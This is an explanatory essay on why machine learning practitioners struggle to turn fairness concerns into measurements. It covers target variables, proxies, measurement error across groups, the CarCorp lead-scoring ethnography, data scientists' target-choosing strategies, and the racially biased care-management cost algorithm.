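# Why machine learning practitioners struggle to turn a fairness concern into a measurement

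## What does it take to turn a fairness concern into a number?

The field of fairness in machine learning deals with how computer systems that learn from data treat different people. Schools, hospitals, lenders and courts use such systems to help decide who gets a service, a loan or bail, and a system that works well on average can still serve some groups badly. Practitioners (anyone who builds or evaluates machine learning systems as part of a job) run fairness assessments, which are quantitative checks of whether a system treats people or groups fairly in some stated sense. The concern usually starts as a question about people, which someone has to turn into something a computer can calculate.

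A school with a limited number of tutoring places might want a model to help allocate them, and a parent might ask whether the places are going fairly to the students who need them. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) gave practitioners nearly the same task, using about 650 student records from Portuguese secondary schools. The records include grades and demographic, social and school-related details, such as the parents' education, but no column shows which students need tutoring.

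The usual technique for such a task is supervised learning. Practitioners gather past cases with recorded outcomes, such as last year's students and their final grades. An algorithm searches those cases for patterns that link what the school knew early in the year to how each student ended up. The result is a model, a rule that uses a new student's details to predict that student's outcome. The recorded outcome that practitioners train the model to predict is the target variable. To test the model, they hold back some of the past cases from training and compare its predictions for those cases with the record.

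If the places go to the wrong students, the harm is allocative, meaning that someone misses out on an opportunity, a resource or information because it was distributed unfairly. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) contrasts this with representational harm, which comes from the way a system depicts or describes a group. One of its examples is image searches for "CEO" that reflect, and arguably exaggerate, the gender stereotype of the job. Researchers have studied allocative harm more, partly because it is easier to put into formulas.

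### The decisions between the question and the number

The first difficulty is defining "need." A student might need tutoring because she is failing, because she would improve a lot with help, or because her family cannot pay for a private tutor. These definitions pick out different students. Someone who is failing because of a long illness may gain little from an extra hour of algebra, while a student with middling grades may gain a lot. Need is a construct, an abstract quality that nobody can observe directly, and the procedure the school chooses to measure it is an operationalization.

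Then someone has to choose a recorded outcome to stand for need, such as a final grade, a failed course, a run of absences or a teacher's referral. Each would be a proxy, a measurable variable used in place of something the school did not or could not measure. Some definitions of need have no good proxy. For example, no school record shows how much a student would have improved with tutoring he never had. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan consider the target variable arguably the hardest thing in a dataset to measure, because practitioners often invent the construct for the project at hand. It also does the most damage when it is wrong, because a biased target is certain to pull predictions away from the intended construct, while an error in another column may not affect them. Researchers have begun to study how practitioners choose targets. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), they interviewed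 fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare, gave them possible outcomes and asked which would make better or worse targets.

Next, the school has to choose which groups to compare. It could compare girls with boys, or students whose parents went to university with those whose parents did not. An overall score can hide a complete failure for one group. In an example from *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021), a test set has 90 people from group A and 10 from group B. A system that is right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B has an accuracy of 90%. A disaggregated evaluation, which measures performance separately for each group, would show 100% for A and zero for B. Comparing groups by a single attribute can also hide differences. The Gender Shades study of three commercial gender classifiers found higher error rates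 for women with darker skin than for women overall or for people with darker skin overall.

A model that assigns tutoring places can pass over a student who needs help or give a place to one who does not. When places are scarce, the second mistake tends to cause the first. The school has to decide which mistake is worse for a group to suffer more often, and people find this hard. The statistician David Hand observed in the 1990s that researchers struggle to say how much worse one kind of misclassification is than another, even when fairness is not at issue.

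The answer affects the choice of fairness metric, a formula that expresses one notion of fairness as a number, usually by comparing groups. The school could compare groups by the share of their students who get a place, the share of their needy students who get one, or the share of their places that go to needy students. The same decisions can look fair by one of these measures and unfair by another.

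Suppose the school picks the simplest metric and finds that 40% of one group and 30% of another get places. It must still decide whether that gap is too large. US hiring guidelines give one of the few official figures, saying that a difference of more than 20% in selection rates may be enough to start a lawsuit. Employers usually apply this as a ratio, so the school's gap of ten percentage points would count as 25%. But Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan stress that the figure is not a strict legal cutoff, because a disparity is illegal only if it is also unjustified or avoidable. Schools also don't have to adopt a rule about hiring. The gap might also come from chance or from some other difference between the groups. Barocas, Guo and colleagues distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test a clear hypothesis and account for every factor that could affect performance, from exploratory ones,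 which only suggest where to look. They consider most of the well-known evaluations exploratory.

The available data limit all of these decisions. A school that never recorded family income cannot compare students by family income, and a data scientist in Sweden told Deng and colleagues that datasets there do not commonly include race. The available data also tend to determine these decisions by default. If grades are the only outcome on file, need will probably come to mean low grades, whatever the parent had in mind.

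### What the system predicts and what the assessment measures

Problem formulation means turning a broad goal or concern into a specific task that data and a model can address. In the tutoring case, the practitioner does this twice, first when deciding what the system will predict and then when deciding what the fairness assessment will measure. The two tasks are easy to confuse because they often use the same column of the same dataset, which is also why the assessment can fail to reveal a mistake in the prediction task.

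Suppose a school has two groups of 100 students, and 40 in each group need tutoring. The school uses a failing grade as its target variable. In group A, all 40 fail. Most of group B attends a campus where teachers tend to pass weak students, so only 20 of the 40 who need tutoring fail. Suppose also that the school's model predicts failing grades perfectly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 100 | 100 |
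| Students who need tutoring | 40 | 40 |
| Students with a failing grade on record | 40 | 20 |
| Students the model selects | 40 | 20 |
| Share of students with failing grades that the model selects | 100% | 100% |
| Share of students in need that the model selects | 100% | 50% |

An assessment that compares the model's selections with the grades finds no errors in either group. Half of the students in group B who need help get none, but only the last row shows this, and the school cannot compute that row because its only record of need is the grades. Passi and Barocas (2019) explain more generally in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* that when the same process has mislabelled both the training data and the test data, the test measures how well the model predicts the label rather than the truth, and "there is simply no way to know when the model is making mistakes".

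Someone might still notice that the model selects twice as many students from group A, but the grades seem to explain this because they show twice as many failing students in that group. A group's base rate is the share of its members who truly have the outcome in question. Nobody can tell from the grades alone whether the two groups' base rates differ or the grades are misleading. Finding out would take evidence from outside the system, such as a test that every student takes under the same conditions.

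This can also happen when the labels are accurate but the model's goal is the problem. Passi and Barocas discuss financial-aid leveraging, a practice in US college admissions in which a university predicts how much each applicant would pay and how big a discount would win that applicant over. In an example they take from a magazine article, a school splits a $20,000 scholarship, enough for one needy student's full tuition, among four wealthier students who will pay the rest, and collects an extra $240,000 over four years. A practitioner who checked whether such a model was equally accurate for rich and poor applicants could find no problem, even though aid was moving towards the rich.

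The assessment can also miss the outcome people care about. The parent asked about places, but a model only produces predictions. If teachers look at the model's list and then choose for themselves, checking the list doesn't assess their choices. Barocas, Guo and colleagues make the same point about face recognition at a workplace door. An operator may decide whom to let in, and a laboratory test on a set of images doesn't measure those decisions.

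### How well supported is the claim that practitioners find this hard?

Deng and colleagues write in their introduction that practitioners often find it hard to formulate the problem appropriately when they translate a real-world fairness question into "a form amenable to quantitative fairness assessment". They are summarising earlier research here, not the results of their own experiment with fairness toolkits, the software libraries that compute fairness metrics.

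The paper cites four works for this claim. Only one is about fairness work, a 2019 study by Kenneth Holstein and colleagues that interviewed and surveyed industry practitioners. Two papers by Samir Passi and Steven Jackson, from 2017 and 2018, examine how data scientists exercise judgment and build trust in their results, and a 2020 paper by Amy Zhang and colleagues looks at how data science workers collaborate. The paper also cites *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, which deals with both halves of the claim, but not in support of this sentence.

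The citations support a broad claim better than the narrower one about fairness. The broad claim is that turning almost any practical question into a data problem takes judgment and negotiation. We can reasonably infer that fairness questions involve the same difficulty, and they probably add to it, since people disagree about what fairness requires. But the claim that this "often" happens with fairness depends heavily on one study.

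The word "appropriately" matters too, because practitioners can nearly always produce some number, and those who do may not feel that anything was difficult. Interviews are therefore much better at finding out how often practitioners report trouble than how often their numbers fail to answer the original question.

### An old problem in statistics

Statisticians described the general difficulty long before anyone discussed it in machine learning. In *Deconstructing Statistical Questions*, Hand (1994) argued that much statistical work gives the right answer to the wrong question, which he called an "error of the third kind". He considered translating a client's question into a statistical one among the hardest parts of an analysis, and said that most teaching skips this step by starting with the question already fixed.

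One of Hand's examples compares two types of car, with two cars of each type. The type 1 cars get 1 and 4 miles per gallon, an average of 2.5, while the type 2 cars both get 2, so type 1 looks more efficient. In gallons per mile, type 1 averages 0.625 and type 2 averages 0.5, so type 2 looks more efficient. Both calculations are correct. Hand suggests that drivers generally want to know how much fuel a given journey will take, which favours gallons per mile, but that is a fact about drivers that no one could learn from the data.

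In another example, from a psychiatric hospital, the share of patients who were men fell slightly between 1970 and 1975, from 46.4% to 46.2%. But it rose both among patients under 65 and among those 65 and over. The reversal happened because the share of patients who were 65 or over, most of them women, grew from 42% to half. The same reversal could occur when a school compares the tutoring rates of boys and girls, first overall and then among students with similar grades. Hand holds that the overall and within-group comparisons are both legitimate and answer different questions.

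Sometimes the choice of question depends on who is asking. When US baseball players went on strike in 1994, they and the club owners disagreed about average pay. *Deluded data science*, published in *Significance*, explains that this dispute is hard to settle with data if one side uses the median and the other the mean.

Hand argued from worked cases, several from published research, and did not try to count how often analysts go wrong. Industry guidance from the same period suggests that many people shared his worry and few knew what to do about it. In *CRISP-DM 1.0*, Chapman, Clinton and colleagues (2000) set out what became the most widely adopted process for data mining projects. The first of its six phases, "business understanding", includes converting the client's objectives into a data mining problem. They warn that analysts who neglect the client's real aims may spend a great deal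 of effort on "the right answers to the wrong questions", which is almost Hand's own phrase. Yet Passi and Barocas call the conversion step "underspecified in the extreme", and the detailed user guide gives it only one bullet point, with a short example from a marketing campaign.

In the guide's main illustration, the business goal is to increase catalogue sales to existing customers, and the data mining goal is to predict how many widgets a customer will buy, given past purchases, demographic details and the price. A model could meet the second goal without helping to meet the first. The customers with the highest predicted purchases may be the ones who would have bought anyway, and sending them more catalogues would do little for sales. A tutoring model that predicts low grades has the same weakness if the school's aim is to raise grades.

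Perhaps nobody can specify the step much further. Hand offered only tentative principles and called constructing better ones "no small task". Like Chapman and colleagues, he essentially advises working out with the client what the client really wants to know. With a fairness concern, it is less clear whom to ask, because the practitioner's client is the school and the parent who raised the question may never take part in the discussion.

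## How do data scientists turn a goal into something a model can predict?

The CRISP-DM guide covers turning a client's objective into a data mining problem in one bullet point. Passi and Barocas describe a company that spent months on this step and still ended up without a usable model. Their study is an ethnography, in which a researcher joins a group and records its ordinary work. Samir Passi worked as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce and media company from June to November 2017, and the company knew he was there to do research. The study draws on more than 50 interviews with data scientists, analysts, managers and executives, and on over 400 pages of notes. All the names in it are pseudonyms.

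### From "lead quality" to a credit score above 500

The project belonged to a subsidiary, CarCorp, that collects the details of people who want to finance a car but have low credit scores (between 300 and 600) or short credit histories. It sells these details, called leads, to car dealers. CarCorp's project manager wanted to use data science to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

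Staff had different ideas about what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. Everyone accepted that a good lead brought the dealer business, and the business team narrowed this to financeability, or how likely the person was to get a loan. But dealers follow different rules for approving loans, so one may finance a customer whom another would refuse. The business and data science teams therefore decided to match each lead with the dealer most likely to finance that person, which made a dealer's decision the target variable for the construct of lead quality.

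This plan failed for lack of data. CarCorp handled nearly two million leads in 2017, but few dealers told it which ones they had approved, and they had little reason to. The data scientists urged the company to start collecting dealers' decisions. In the meantime, the two teams looked for existing data they could use in place of those decisions.

Credit scores looked promising because dealers rely on them. Ron, a business analyst, explained that two people with the same age, income and housing payment can have very different scores, and a dealer may be able to finance only one of them. But US law stops CarCorp from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without a person's explicit consent, and people have no reason to give it, since CarCorp doesn't make the loans. The company had only approximate ranges, which some of its suppliers attached to about 10% of the leads. Adding these ranges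 improved predictions of who would get a loan, so the business team wondered whether a model could predict the range for the other 90%.

The next obstacle was that the suppliers' credit score ranges overlapped. One supplier might put a person with a score of 490 in a 476–525 range and another in a 451–500 range. While Alex, a data scientist, was trying to reconcile the ranges, the business analysts proposed a shortcut. Alex could sort everyone into two classes, above and below 500, because market analysis and word of mouth suggested that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan. The team had started by asking which leads were good for dealers and was now asking which people had a credit score above 500.

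The shortcut removed most of the overlap, but many leads still fell between 476 and 525, and Alex's models did little better than chance at separating those above 500 from those below. Mistakes in this range mattered most because the company wanted to find people just above 500.

Passi and Steven Jackson's *Trust in Data Science* (2018) evidently describes the same project under other pseudonyms, with matching quotations and dates. They report that the data scientist eventually reached 76% accuracy by deleting every lead in the 476–525 range. By "accuracy" they mean the share of leads the model placed above 500 that really were above 500, so the figure ignores people above 500 whom the model missed. It also leaves out everyone near 500. The figure didn't impress the business team. Nobody could explain to them why the model made particular decisions, and they didn't trust it enough to run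 a trial.

The data scientists tried adding free data, such as tax statistics by postal area, but it didn't help. They considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but Alex could not tell whether it would help without having it, and they decided against it. Two months later the company halted the project. Alex blamed the data, while Ron thought the trouble was the problem itself, because everyone who applies for this kind of loan has trouble getting credit, for thousands of reasons, such as gambling or divorce, that no dataset captures. Both explanations were about why it is hard to tell scores above 500 from scores below it. The wider question was whether CarCorp could give dealers better leads, but by then nobody could think of another way to pose that question with the data they had.

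### Which version would have been fairer?

Passi and Barocas compare how the two versions would have affected people looking for a loan. Suppose someone has a credit score of 480 and a steady job. The matching model would search for dealers who had financed similar people and send her details to the most promising one, unless her chances there were too low. The credit score model would class her as a bad lead, and she might never hear from a dealer, even if some had lent to people with similar scores before. Matching looks better if the aim is to give as many people as possible a chance of a loan.

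But a matching model learns from dealers' past decisions, including any prejudice in them. If a dealer has rarely financed people from one part of town, the model will send that dealer few of them. A credit score cutoff doesn't depend on dealers' habits, so it could lead them to consider people they would otherwise have overlooked. The cutoff may be the better choice for anyone mainly worried about bias among dealers. Passi and Barocas think it is far from obvious which concern is more serious.

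Both arguments depend on facts missing from the study. The case for the cutoff holds only if credit scores are less biased than dealers, and Passi and Barocas offer no evidence on this. The case for matching holds only if dealers finance quite a few people with scores below 500. Alex believed that a dealer would "simply kill the deal" for anyone below that score. If Alex was right, a model trained on dealers' decisions would have learned to turn away most of the same people as the cutoff. CarCorp had too few recorded decisions to check this.

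The team never explicitly debated any of this. The available data, the cost of new data and the needs of the business drove each change to the target, and the ethical consequences changed with it without anyone choosing them. This is a single project, although Passi and Barocas say they saw similar dynamics in several others at the company. It also never reached the stage where it could help or harm a borrower, so they compare the ethics of two designs, not their observed effects.

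A fairness assessment at the end would have come too late to show whether women and men had an equal chance of a loan, because CarCorp still had very little data on who got one. Comparing the final model's accuracy for men and women would have shown only how well it predicted whether people in each group scored above or below 500, in data without the hardest cases.

### Making do with the data on file

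The availability of data can shape a project even when no money is at stake. Passi and Jackson (2017), in *Data Vision*, observed a series of university workshops where students learned to analyse literature by computer. Only one student was interested in English Gothic novels, but the group chose them because a complete digital set seemed easier to get than the alternatives.

The students then tried to write a program that would pick out everything the characters said, using quotation marks as a proxy for speech. The first novel they tested had no quoted speech, only a stray mark left by a scanning error. Some authors marked speech with dashes, but others used dashes for unfinished sentences. By the end of the workshop, the program still didn't work reliably. The students could find its mistakes by reading the books, but a hospital cannot look up a patient's "need" in the same way.

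Passi and Jackson conclude that data analysis is based on rules but not bound by them. The steps of an algorithm are fixed, but someone has to decide how they apply to each new dataset.

The interviews for *Measurement as Bricolage* suggest that experienced data scientists make do with what they have. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making things out of whatever materials are at hand. In the traditional social science approach to measurement, a researcher defines a quality such as mathematical ability, designs a test for it, and only then collects data. But the fifteen data scientists interviewed, eight in education and seven in healthcare, usually had to start from data that someone else had collected for another purpose.

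Each interview took about an hour. Participants first described a past project and how they had picked its target, and then worked through a hypothetical task. Those in healthcare imagined building a model to help emergency departments spot patients with high "medical acuity", meaning those who are seriously ill. They could choose among five recorded outcomes:

- admission to hospital
- a return to the emergency department within three days
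- death in hospital
- a stay of 12 hours
- admission to intensive care within 12 hours

Participants in education imagined an early warning system for 15- and 16-year-olds who were "academically at risk". The outcomes it could predict were dropping out, low final grades, a suspension or expulsion, and course completion. The interviewers gave them the base rate of each outcome and asked which would make better or worse targets. They then showed how well a model could predict each one and asked again.

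Participants could often see what was wrong with a proxy. One pointed out that a patient may spend 12 hours in an emergency department because it is crowded or short of staff, whatever the patient's condition. The interviewers used the task to hear how people reasoned and did not count how many changed their minds once they saw the performance figures.

The interviewers found that data scientists weigh five criteria when they choose a target. One is validity, or how well the target captures what they mean to measure. Another is predictive performance, or how closely a model's predictions match the recorded outcomes. The others are simplicity, portability (how easily the task carries over to another place or institution) and the resources the task requires.

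Practical concerns often conflict with validity. A director at a large education company considered an essay-scoring model that combined several outcomes, which might have been more valid, but dropped it because the "extra bells and whistles" made the code less reliable. Another participant, working on an online mathematics tutor, wanted better evidence of what students knew but would not recommend more tests because they would take time away from lessons. A third used coarse health information about animals so that a model could work in different veterinary clinics.

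### Five ways to change a target

When a target fell short, participants changed it or looked for another. The interviewers identified five strategies, which they call piggybacking, composing, swapping, bridging and refining.

Piggybacking means reusing a formulation from a similar setting. For a university admissions model, one participant suggested predicting whether an applicant's college grade point average would exceed 3.0, because other teams had done so. A precedent saves time and is easy to defend, but it may not suit the new setting. The director of the essay-scoring project borrowed the field's most prominent performance measure, quadratic weighted kappa, which rates how well two sets of scores agree and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The model that did best on this measure almost never awarded the top mark of six, yet some students rewrote their essays 30 to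 60 times trying to get one. The director switched to a measure that left some chance of a six.

Composing means combining several outcomes into one target. A participant who wanted to measure the "academic work ethic" of new college students built a model that predicted their school grades from their standardised test scores, and treated the gap between actual and predicted grades as work ethic. A student with a 2.9 average whose test scores predicted a 3.5 would get −0.6, a sign of poor work ethic. The measure had some support, since the participant, who also taught first-year students, noticed that those with low scores were more willing to copy homework, and the predictions matched later records of who stayed and graduated.

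But other things could produce the same gap. A student may have been ill, had a job after school or gone to a school that marks strictly. If one group of students is more likely to attend such schools, this measure will make the group look lazy. Even if the measure matches graduation records, it could still be picking up these other causes, because illness and paid work can also stop people from graduating.

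Colleagues may also distrust composite targets. Another participant tried to measure student "engagement" with a latent variable model, which infers a hidden quality from several visible signs. Engineers and product managers distrusted the model when it showed no improvement from features they believed in. The participant went back to single outcomes that they regarded as "hard data", but acknowledged that the latent variable model had advantages for validity.

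Swapping means replacing one outcome with another. A participant predicting "health complications" from diabetes started with a heart condition, found it hard to predict, and changed to a measure of kidney function that was closely tied to the available blood and urine biomarkers. The change was controversial because some of these inputs were closely related to the definition of the outcome, so the model may partly have been predicting information already in its inputs. The participant accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a new method, but would have worried more about a model for use in a clinic. CarCorp also made a swap when it moved from dealers' decisions to credit scores, but it did so because data was missing.

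Bridging means using a widely available outcome in place of a trusted but scarce one, and checking it against the scarce one where possible. The participant who worked on the mathematics tutor wanted to know whether rewriting the lessons had helped weak readers, but had reading test scores from only a small fraction of schools. A model that used students' performance on an early lesson predicted those scores reasonably well, so the participant used it to estimate reading ability at the other schools. These estimates indicated that the rewritten lessons had helped weak readers a lot. Whether this holds for all schools depends on how similar the schools with test scores are to those without.

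Refining means adjusting the rules that decide who counts as having the outcome. Animal medicine lacks the mature disease codes that human medicine has, so a participant worked with vets to define conditions such as diabetes in dogs. They looked for animals that the current rules had misclassified, changed the rules and tried again, 20 to 30 times. The participant accepted about 10% of diseases still being wrongly labelled, as long as the definition covered the main features. For a fairness assessment of a model about people, it would also matter who was in that 10%, because errors spread evenly across groups could do much less harm than the same number concentrated in one.

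### A fixed bar for accuracy and a flexible one for validity

Participants applied some criteria more strictly than others. They often tolerated flaws in validity if the alternative was more complicated or expensive, especially if they thought little was at stake. Several had firm cutoffs for predictive performance. One used an AU-ROC of 0.7 to decide whether a project should go ahead.

The AU-ROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks people. It is based on every possible pair of one student who dropped out and one who did not. The AU-ROC is the share of these pairs in which the model gives the higher risk score to the student who dropped out, with ties counting as half. With two dropouts and three other students there are six pairs, so a model that ranks five of them correctly has an AU-ROC of 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives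 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model therefore meets a cutoff of 0.7 if it ranks at least seven in ten pairs correctly.

This number depends on the outcome the data scientist chose. In the earlier tutoring example, where teachers on one campus passed weak students, a model that predicted failing grades perfectly would have an AU-ROC of 1 and still miss half of the students in group B who needed help. A data scientist whose model falls below 0.7 can also reach that threshold by choosing an outcome that is easier to predict, but the model may be no better at serving the project's goal.

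The interviewers suggest that people are stricter about performance than validity because performance is easy to express as a single number, whereas judging validity takes several kinds of evidence. In several projects, they found signs of what they call standard erosion, in which people relaxed their standards for validity each time they changed the target, to gain performance or simplicity.

Even so, these data scientists did think about validity. The interviews only partly support the philosopher Alexander Mussgnug's argument that practitioners recast measurement problems as prediction problems and so avoid asking whether they are measuring the right thing. Participants relied heavily on predictive performance, but they also looked for irrelevant causes of an outcome, asked former teachers to explain the marks on individual essays and checked predictions with clinicians. They mostly did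 so without using the formal vocabulary of measurement theory. However, the sample probably makes the profession look better than it is. The interviewers recruited through their own professional networks and required either graduate training in the field or at least a year of work in it, and many of the cleverest solutions came from very experienced people.

One participant gave up a project over validity alone, even though it had strong support. The aim was to flag patients in general care who might have celiac disease, an immune reaction to gluten, and the first model predicted test results accurately. Then the participant realised that doctors had tested only the patients they thought looked ill enough. The clinic wanted to use the model on everyone who came in, including people with no obvious signs, and the team could not tell from the data how well it would work on them. The team considered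 several workarounds, but none was feasible.

This project would have passed a performance cutoff, because the test data had the same gap as the training data. The participant noticed the gap by asking how patients came to be in the dataset, which the interviewers attributed partly to the participant's personal interest in biostatistics. The participant learned only after the project ended that the field had a method suited to the problem, the case-control study. CarCorp's team, in contrast, stopped because it could not make an accurate model, and might well have continued with a credit score cutoff if it had.

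### What clients and colleagues contribute

A data scientist rarely chooses a target alone, and agreeing on one does not settle which errors the model should avoid most. Passi and Jackson describe another project at the same company, to predict which customers of an online marketing service would cancel. Whether a customer had canceled was clear and on record. Only 20% to 30% of the customers whom the models flagged canceled, which dismayed a business analyst who had hoped for 80% or 90%. But the subsidiary's chief technology officer said it would be "gold" to have a list of 2,700 customers that included all 500 who were likely to leave, even though only about 19% of the customers on such a list would cancel. At least at first, he cared most about missing nobody who would leave, while the data scientists concentrated on not flagging customers who would have stayed.

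The business analysts also judged the models by intuition. They called the models useful within minutes of seeing the results, because the factors with the most weight were ones they already focused on. When they asked why a factor they considered important was not in the top ten, the project manager replied that the business might already be handling it so well that it no longer predicted cancellations. That may be true, but it means that disagreement with the analysts' intuition did not count against the models, even though agreement had counted in their favor. Passi and Jackson warn that relying on intuition can hide bias and make it seem natural.

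Clients may have settled part of the problem before a data scientist arrives. For *Orienting, Framing, Bridging, Magic, and Counseling*, Kross and Guo (2021) interviewed ten data scientists who worked with clients in companies and universities. Some joined at the start of a project. Others found that the client already had a dataset or technique in mind, wanted a specific value calculated, or had tried an analysis and failed. The data scientists then had to question the client's assumptions to find the underlying problem, often when the client had more power than they did. Most of them analysed data to inform decisions rather than build predictive models, so their experience may not fully apply to a project like CarCorp's.

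Clients and managers also tend to be absent when data scientists make the detailed choices. In *How do Data Science Workers Collaborate?*, Zhang, Muller and Wang (2020) surveyed 183 IBM employees about a recent project. Managers and the people who communicate results took part in planning at the start and evaluation at the end, but were largely absent while others obtained and prepared the data and trained the model. Subject-matter experts were involved throughout. Respondents reported little use of documents while they were preparing the variables for a model, which suggests that teams were not recording their decisions then. A manager could easily miss a decision such as deleting all the leads between 476 and 525.

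Zhang and colleagues also asked who helped check for bias. Technical staff and subject specialists did most of the checking, managers and communicators were minimally involved, and there was again little sign of documentation. The answers suggest that the people who set a project's goals were often absent when someone decided what "bias" would mean. The respondents were volunteers from a single company describing their own work in early 2019, so the pattern may differ elsewhere or have changed since.

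This is the closest any of these studies comes to fairness assessments. The others follow people as they decide what a system should predict, and nobody in them tries to measure whether it treats people fairly. The habits they describe could plausibly carry over, since a fairness assessment also needs a proxy and often has to use data collected for something else. But a data scientist choosing a prediction target can compare predictions with a recorded outcome and see whether a score improves, while someone designing a fairness assessment has no recorded correct answers about fairness to compare with.

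## Why can a reasonable proxy give the wrong answer about fairness?

Practitioners usually assess fairness by comparing a model's predictions with the recorded outcome within each group. The recorded outcome is a proxy, so this works only if it captures the construct equally well in every group. A proxy can be sensible, widely used and accurate on average, yet still be less accurate for some groups than for others.

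*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) analyses the problem using measurement modeling, a framework from the social sciences. A measurement model is a set of assumptions that link a construct to things people can observe and record. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms described in fairness research come from mismatches between a construct and its operationalization, and that computer scientists tend to miss these mismatches because they treat the two as the same thing.

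### Errors that differ between groups

Their simplest case is a person's height. Each reading from a ruler is the true height plus an error:

measured height = true height + error

Averaging many measurements tends to cancel out errors when some are too high and others too low, but not when most errors go in the same direction, as they do with heights on dating sites. Jacobs and Wallach cite research showing that men and women both exaggerate their height, but that men do so more often and by more. Suppose men add 3 cm on average and women add 1 cm. A comparison based on their profiles would overstate the average height difference between the sexes by 2 cm, and collecting more profiles would not correct the error.

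Nobody can measure a construct such as socioeconomic status directly, the way a researcher could check the profiles with a tape measure. A practitioner who uses income as a proxy for it assumes both that income reflects status and that the recorded figure reflects income. The first assumption fails for an artist who earns little but has a large fortune. The second failed in the UK's Universal Credit benefits system, which added up the wages each claimant received within a one-month window. Human Rights Watch reported that someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result.

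Risk of reoffending is even harder to measure. COMPAS, a risk assessment tool used in the US justice system, defines recidivism as a new arrest for a misdemeanor or felony within two years. This counts people whom the police wrongly arrest and misses people who commit crimes without being caught. The size of the error depends partly on where the police are looking. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites a study of Seattle, where concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. A model trained on such arrests would overstate the difference in offending between the two groups, and an assessment based on the same arrests would miss the error, like the tutoring assessment based on grades.

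### Three ways a target variable can be unfair

Unequal measurement error is one of three ways the choice of target can disadvantage a group. Passi and Barocas describe all three using hiring as their example, drawing on *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), an essay on data mining and US discrimination law.

The target may be more common in one group. An employer who wants "good" employees might decide to predict who will stay in the job longest. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), which Barocas and Selbst prepared for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, describes Evolv, a company that found distance from home to work to be one of the best predictors of staff turnover. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, distance can be closely tied to race, so Evolv left it out of its model. The records in a case like this may be perfectly accurate. Barocas and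 Selbst call such models "too good" because they pick up a real difference between groups. The employer then has to ask whether staying a long time matters enough to justify the effect, and whether another target would serve the business as well and exclude fewer people from one group.

The target may also be recorded less accurately for one group. If supervisors have rated disabled workers lower than others for equally good work, a model trained to predict those ratings will also underrate disabled workers.

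Finally, the available information may predict the target less accurately for one group. Employers give a lot of weight to the reputation of an applicant's university, partly because this information is free. If capable people in one group are less likely to have attended a prestigious university, reputation will be a poor way to identify them, and the model will make more mistakes about that group. More detailed information might fix this, but the employer would have to pay for it.

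Comparing error rates between groups can show that a target is harder to predict for one group, and comparing selection rates can show that the target is less common in one group. Neither comparison can show that the target was recorded less accurately for one group.

### A perfect model with an unfair result

Suppose a health system gives patients a place in a special program if it expects to spend at least 10,000 on them next year. Each condition costs 1,000 to treat in group A but 800 in group B, because people in group B get less care for the same illness. The health system's model predicts every patient's cost perfectly.

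| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per condition | 1,000 | 800 |
| Spending on a patient with 10 conditions | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Does that patient get a place? | Yes | No |
| Conditions needed to reach the cutoff | 10 | 12.5 |

Conditions are counted in whole numbers, so a patient in group B needs at least 13 to get in. A patient in group B with 12 conditions is turned away, while a patient in group A with 10 gets in.

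As in the tutoring example, an assessor who compares the predictions with the record will find no errors in either group. Improving the model's accuracy can't help, because its predictions already match the record.

Comparing the share of each group that gets a place may not reveal the problem either. Suppose people in group B also tend to be sicker, with 25% more conditions than people in group A at every point in the range. Their extra conditions exactly offset the lower spending on each one (1.25 × 800 = 1,000), so both groups have the same costs and get the same share of places. Patients in group B have to be 25% sicker to get in, but the error rates and selection rates are equal, so someone has to count conditions to find the problem.

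### The care management algorithm

Something very similar happened in American health care. Many health systems run care management programs, which give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

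Ideally, a health system would choose the patients who would benefit most, but it cannot know in advance who they are. It assumes that they are the patients with the greatest needs, and uses an algorithm that treats future medical costs as a proxy for need. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms. They had its inputs, its outputs, the outcome it was trained to predict, and records of what later happened to the patients, whereas outsiders usually see only a commercial algorithm's outputs.

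Their main sample came from primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. It included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all insured. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their risk scores were at or above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who could consider enrolling them.

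The algorithm looked fair when judged by cost, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. At the median score, for instance, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But the algorithm looked unfair when judged by health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

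Both results can be true because the hospital's patients did not get the same care for the same illness. Care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their costs were lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes from earlier research. Poorer patients may struggle to get time off work or transport to a clinic, even with insurance. Discrimination and distrust may also contribute. In one randomised trial, Black patients were more likely to accept recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black.

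Comparing selection rates would have been misleading. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic cutoff, so the algorithm might have seemed to favour them. But they were sicker on average, and their share should have been even larger if places went by need.

In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

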